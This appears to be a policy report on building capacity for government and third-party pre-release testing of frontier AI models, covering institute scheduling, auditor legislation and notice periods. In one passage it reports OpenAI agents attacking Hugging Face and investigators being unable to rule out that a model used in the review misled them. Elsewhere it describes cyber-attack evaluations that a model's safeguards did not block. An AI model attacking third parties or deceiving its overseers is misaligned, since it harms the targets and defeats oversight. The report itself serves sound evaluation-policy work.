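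METR (2025) compared developers' own safety policies and found that they often set times for testing during training. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, lists factors that should affect the timing, including planned increases in a model's size and whether the developer could reverse the release. By that reasoning, open-weight models need the earliest tests, because their release can't be reversed. The report also covers how to choose which training runs to test more fully, which would help an institute avoid wasting time on models that are never released.

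Published government tests have started later than this. AISI's snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and the two saved versions of GPT-5.5 seem to have been close to the released models.

Testing earlier has its own problems. Late training can transform a model, as it did when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, and testers cannot examine safeguards that the developer has not added yet. Testers would also have to do some of their work twice. Developers would have to share secret models for longer, which increases the risk of leaks.

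### Sharing work between institutes

If two institutes with two teams each tried to test every release from OpenAI and Anthropic, they would be busy at the same times and miss the same models. If each test had taken three weeks, both institutes would have missed 14 of the 35 models released in the past year, based on their actual launch dates. If they had divided the releases between them, they would have worked like a single institute with four teams and missed three.

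The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI shows what two institutes can produce in a week. They gave the model ten attempts at AISI's 32-step simulated attack, The Last Ones. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench it scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never ran code of its choice on the target. The best models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

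NIST presents all the results as joint, so it is unclear how much work each institute saved. The institutes also ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They based the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is less certain than the scores of other models.

A second test is mostly duplication if it repeats the same tasks with the same settings and no decision depends on the result. Retesting is useful when the first result is surprising, rests on little evidence or could affect a launch. For example, one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so ten more attempts would be well worth running. Using a different method can be even more informative. It was also reasonable to plan another test of Kimi K3 for when its weights came out, because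 the institutes could then run the model on their own machines.

Sharing fails when one partner loses access or has to stop. AISI says its 2024 agreement with CAISI included sharing access to models, but this did not prevent the dispute in September 2026. If CAISI had left all cyber tests to AISI, neither institute would have run the riskiest ones during AISI's nine-week pause. Each institute needs to keep enough skill in every area to take over from the other.

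### Outside evaluators

Private organisations already test some models for developers, as Irregular and SecureBio did for GPT-6 Astra. Several proposals would give such organisations an official role.

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was adequate, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. These audits would take place at least twice a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the sponsors argue that private auditors are "inherently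 more agile than a federal regulator". But the draft would not force companies to follow their auditors' recommendations, as Transformer points out.

In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It is now H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would require continuing assessments only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A new under secretary of commerce, rather than CAISI, would license the auditors.

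Neither version would ensure a test before each release. If OpenAI and Anthropic each received a report every six months, there would be four reports a year for about 35 releases. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would also have to report within seven days of deciding that a new ability had invalidated its earlier findings. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after a substantial modification. In both cases, the model might already be on sale. Auditors would raise coverage only if the law required a test before launch and governments accepted the auditor's test in place of their own.

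However, licensed auditors would get better access than AISI, which cannot always see a model's full written reasoning. The bill would entitle them to access the staff, systems and unredacted records they reasonably needed, and their audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

Independence is harder to secure, because the developer would choose and pay its auditor. The bill would require auditors to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it had given no warning. But the bill would shield auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That might persuade more firms to become auditors, but it would remove one reason to be careful.

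METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shows how dependent an outside evaluator can become on the company it is investigating. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and took six days instead of the planned two, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI was the investigation's main funder and also supplied its most important tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used to read the records of about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

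California has begun to regulate AI auditors. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state until 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A companion law requires a register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared California's rules would conflict with other standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws might improve audits, but won't necessarily lead to more of them.

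*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. It concludes that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" for this to work. The advocacy group ARI went further in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), warning that without mandatory outside verification, California might enforce SB 53 only against egregious violations.

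The Carnegie report also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are hard to avoid when most experts on frontier AI safety work at AI companies, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) observed. A rule that excluded everyone with ties to the industry would leave few qualified auditors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using research centres that the US government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The paper's main concern is the June executive order, under which the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The centres would provide an outside check,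 though federal agencies would still make the final decision.

This would avoid the problem of relying on developers' money but create a milder conflict of interest, because the centres would depend on the Defense Department for contracts while checking the work of the NSA, which is part of that department. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time, which matters when the government has at most 30 days. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", which might settle whether a foreign institute like AISI qualifies.

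### A fixed notice period

A law could require developers to give an institute access to a new model a set number of days before launch. The June order sets only a voluntary maximum number of days. The FRONTIER Act has no notice period, and the report it requires on a new model is due "before, or concurrently with" the launch.

If the notice period is longer than the test, a model can wait until a team is free instead of going untested. Three teams running three-week tests on the 35 releases, in order of arrival, would have missed seven with exactly three weeks' notice, three with 30 days' notice, and one with five weeks' notice. Extending notice from three weeks to five would have been more useful than adding a fourth team, which would still have left three releases untested.

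A notice period would delay each model, but it would not necessarily reduce the number released each year, because developers could work on the next model while they wait. Urgent security fixes would need an exemption, but developers might then describe ordinary updates as fixes. Developers might also keep changing a model after handing it over, so the law would have to specify which changes restart the notice period.

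### Fewer or slower releases

Testing capacity takes years to build, so a government could try to reduce the number of models released instead. At its past rate, AISI could have tested every release that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024. Many smaller releases offer customers only a modest improvement, while each untested one could have a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed. With fewer models, testers could also spend longer on each.

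A government could cap the number of releases, or allow a launch only when a team had finished its test. The US government has delayed individual launches, such as that of GPT-5.6 by 13 days, but it hasn't limited the total. The FRONTIER Act would likewise let the commerce secretary suspend individual models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

A cap would have serious drawbacks. Developers with established relationships would probably get the first test slots, while a new competitor might wait for months. Officials who controlled the slots could favour friendly companies. Customers would depend on fewer suppliers, so each failure or government order would affect more of them. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers could turn to rivals, but switching would have been harder in a market with only one or two leading models.

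A cap also wouldn't affect foreign releases. TechInformed reported that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the joint assessment, and no American or British limit would have stopped it. The best open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks, so a long delay to American models could let them catch up. Customers might then switch to models that no government had tested before release, even as testing covered more of the American ones.

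Developers could respond to a cap by combining several updates into one large release, which would need a longer test, or by using their best models internally for longer.

Spacing releases out would bring much of the benefit at a lower cost. If the 35 releases had been evenly spaced, about ten days apart, three teams could have given every one a three-week test. An institute could offer developers dates when it had a team free. It would probably have to manage the calendar itself, because rival developers who agreed on launch dates could break competition law. A few days' delay would often be enough, but a developer might still refuse if a competitor was about to launch.

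### A worked case: 35 releases and three teams

With the President's full budget request for 2027, CAISI might have enough people for three teams. Giving all 35 releases a three-week test would take 105 team-weeks. If the 11 flagships got three weeks each and the other 24 releases got one, the total would fall to 57.

The table compares the two policies, using both Erlang's formula and the actual launch dates. It assumes that developers give access three weeks before launch and that a model goes untested if no team is free when it arrives.

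| Teams | Full tests for all: missed by formula | Full tests for all: missed on actual dates | Short tests for updates: missed by formula | Short tests for updates: missed on actual dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 14 of 35 | 22% | 6 of 35 |
| 3 | 21% | 7 of 35 | 8% | 1 of 35 |
| 4 | 10% | 3 of 35 | 2% | none |

Given the actual release dates, switching from full to short tests would raise three teams' coverage from 80 to 97 percent. With full tests, the teams would miss seven releases. These would include a flagship, Claude Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2, because all three teams would have been busy with lesser models when it arrived. With short tests, they would miss a single release, one of the three that came out on 22 September.

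Even that model could have been tested. A one-week test can start up to two weeks late and still finish before launch, so three teams could have covered all 35. Two teams could have too, but only with no delays, because one test would have started on the last possible day.

The saving depends on which models get the short test. A week is probably too little for OpenAI's two cyber models and two biology models, which are not flagships but are built for dangerous subjects. Giving those four a full test would raise the total to 65 team-weeks and the formula's estimate of missed releases from 8 percent to 10 percent. On the actual dates, three teams would miss one release even if they could delay the short tests. All three would be busy with full tests of GPT-6 Rosalind, GPT-6 Cyber and Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 when GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, arrived, so the institute would have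 to cut one of those tests short to examine it.
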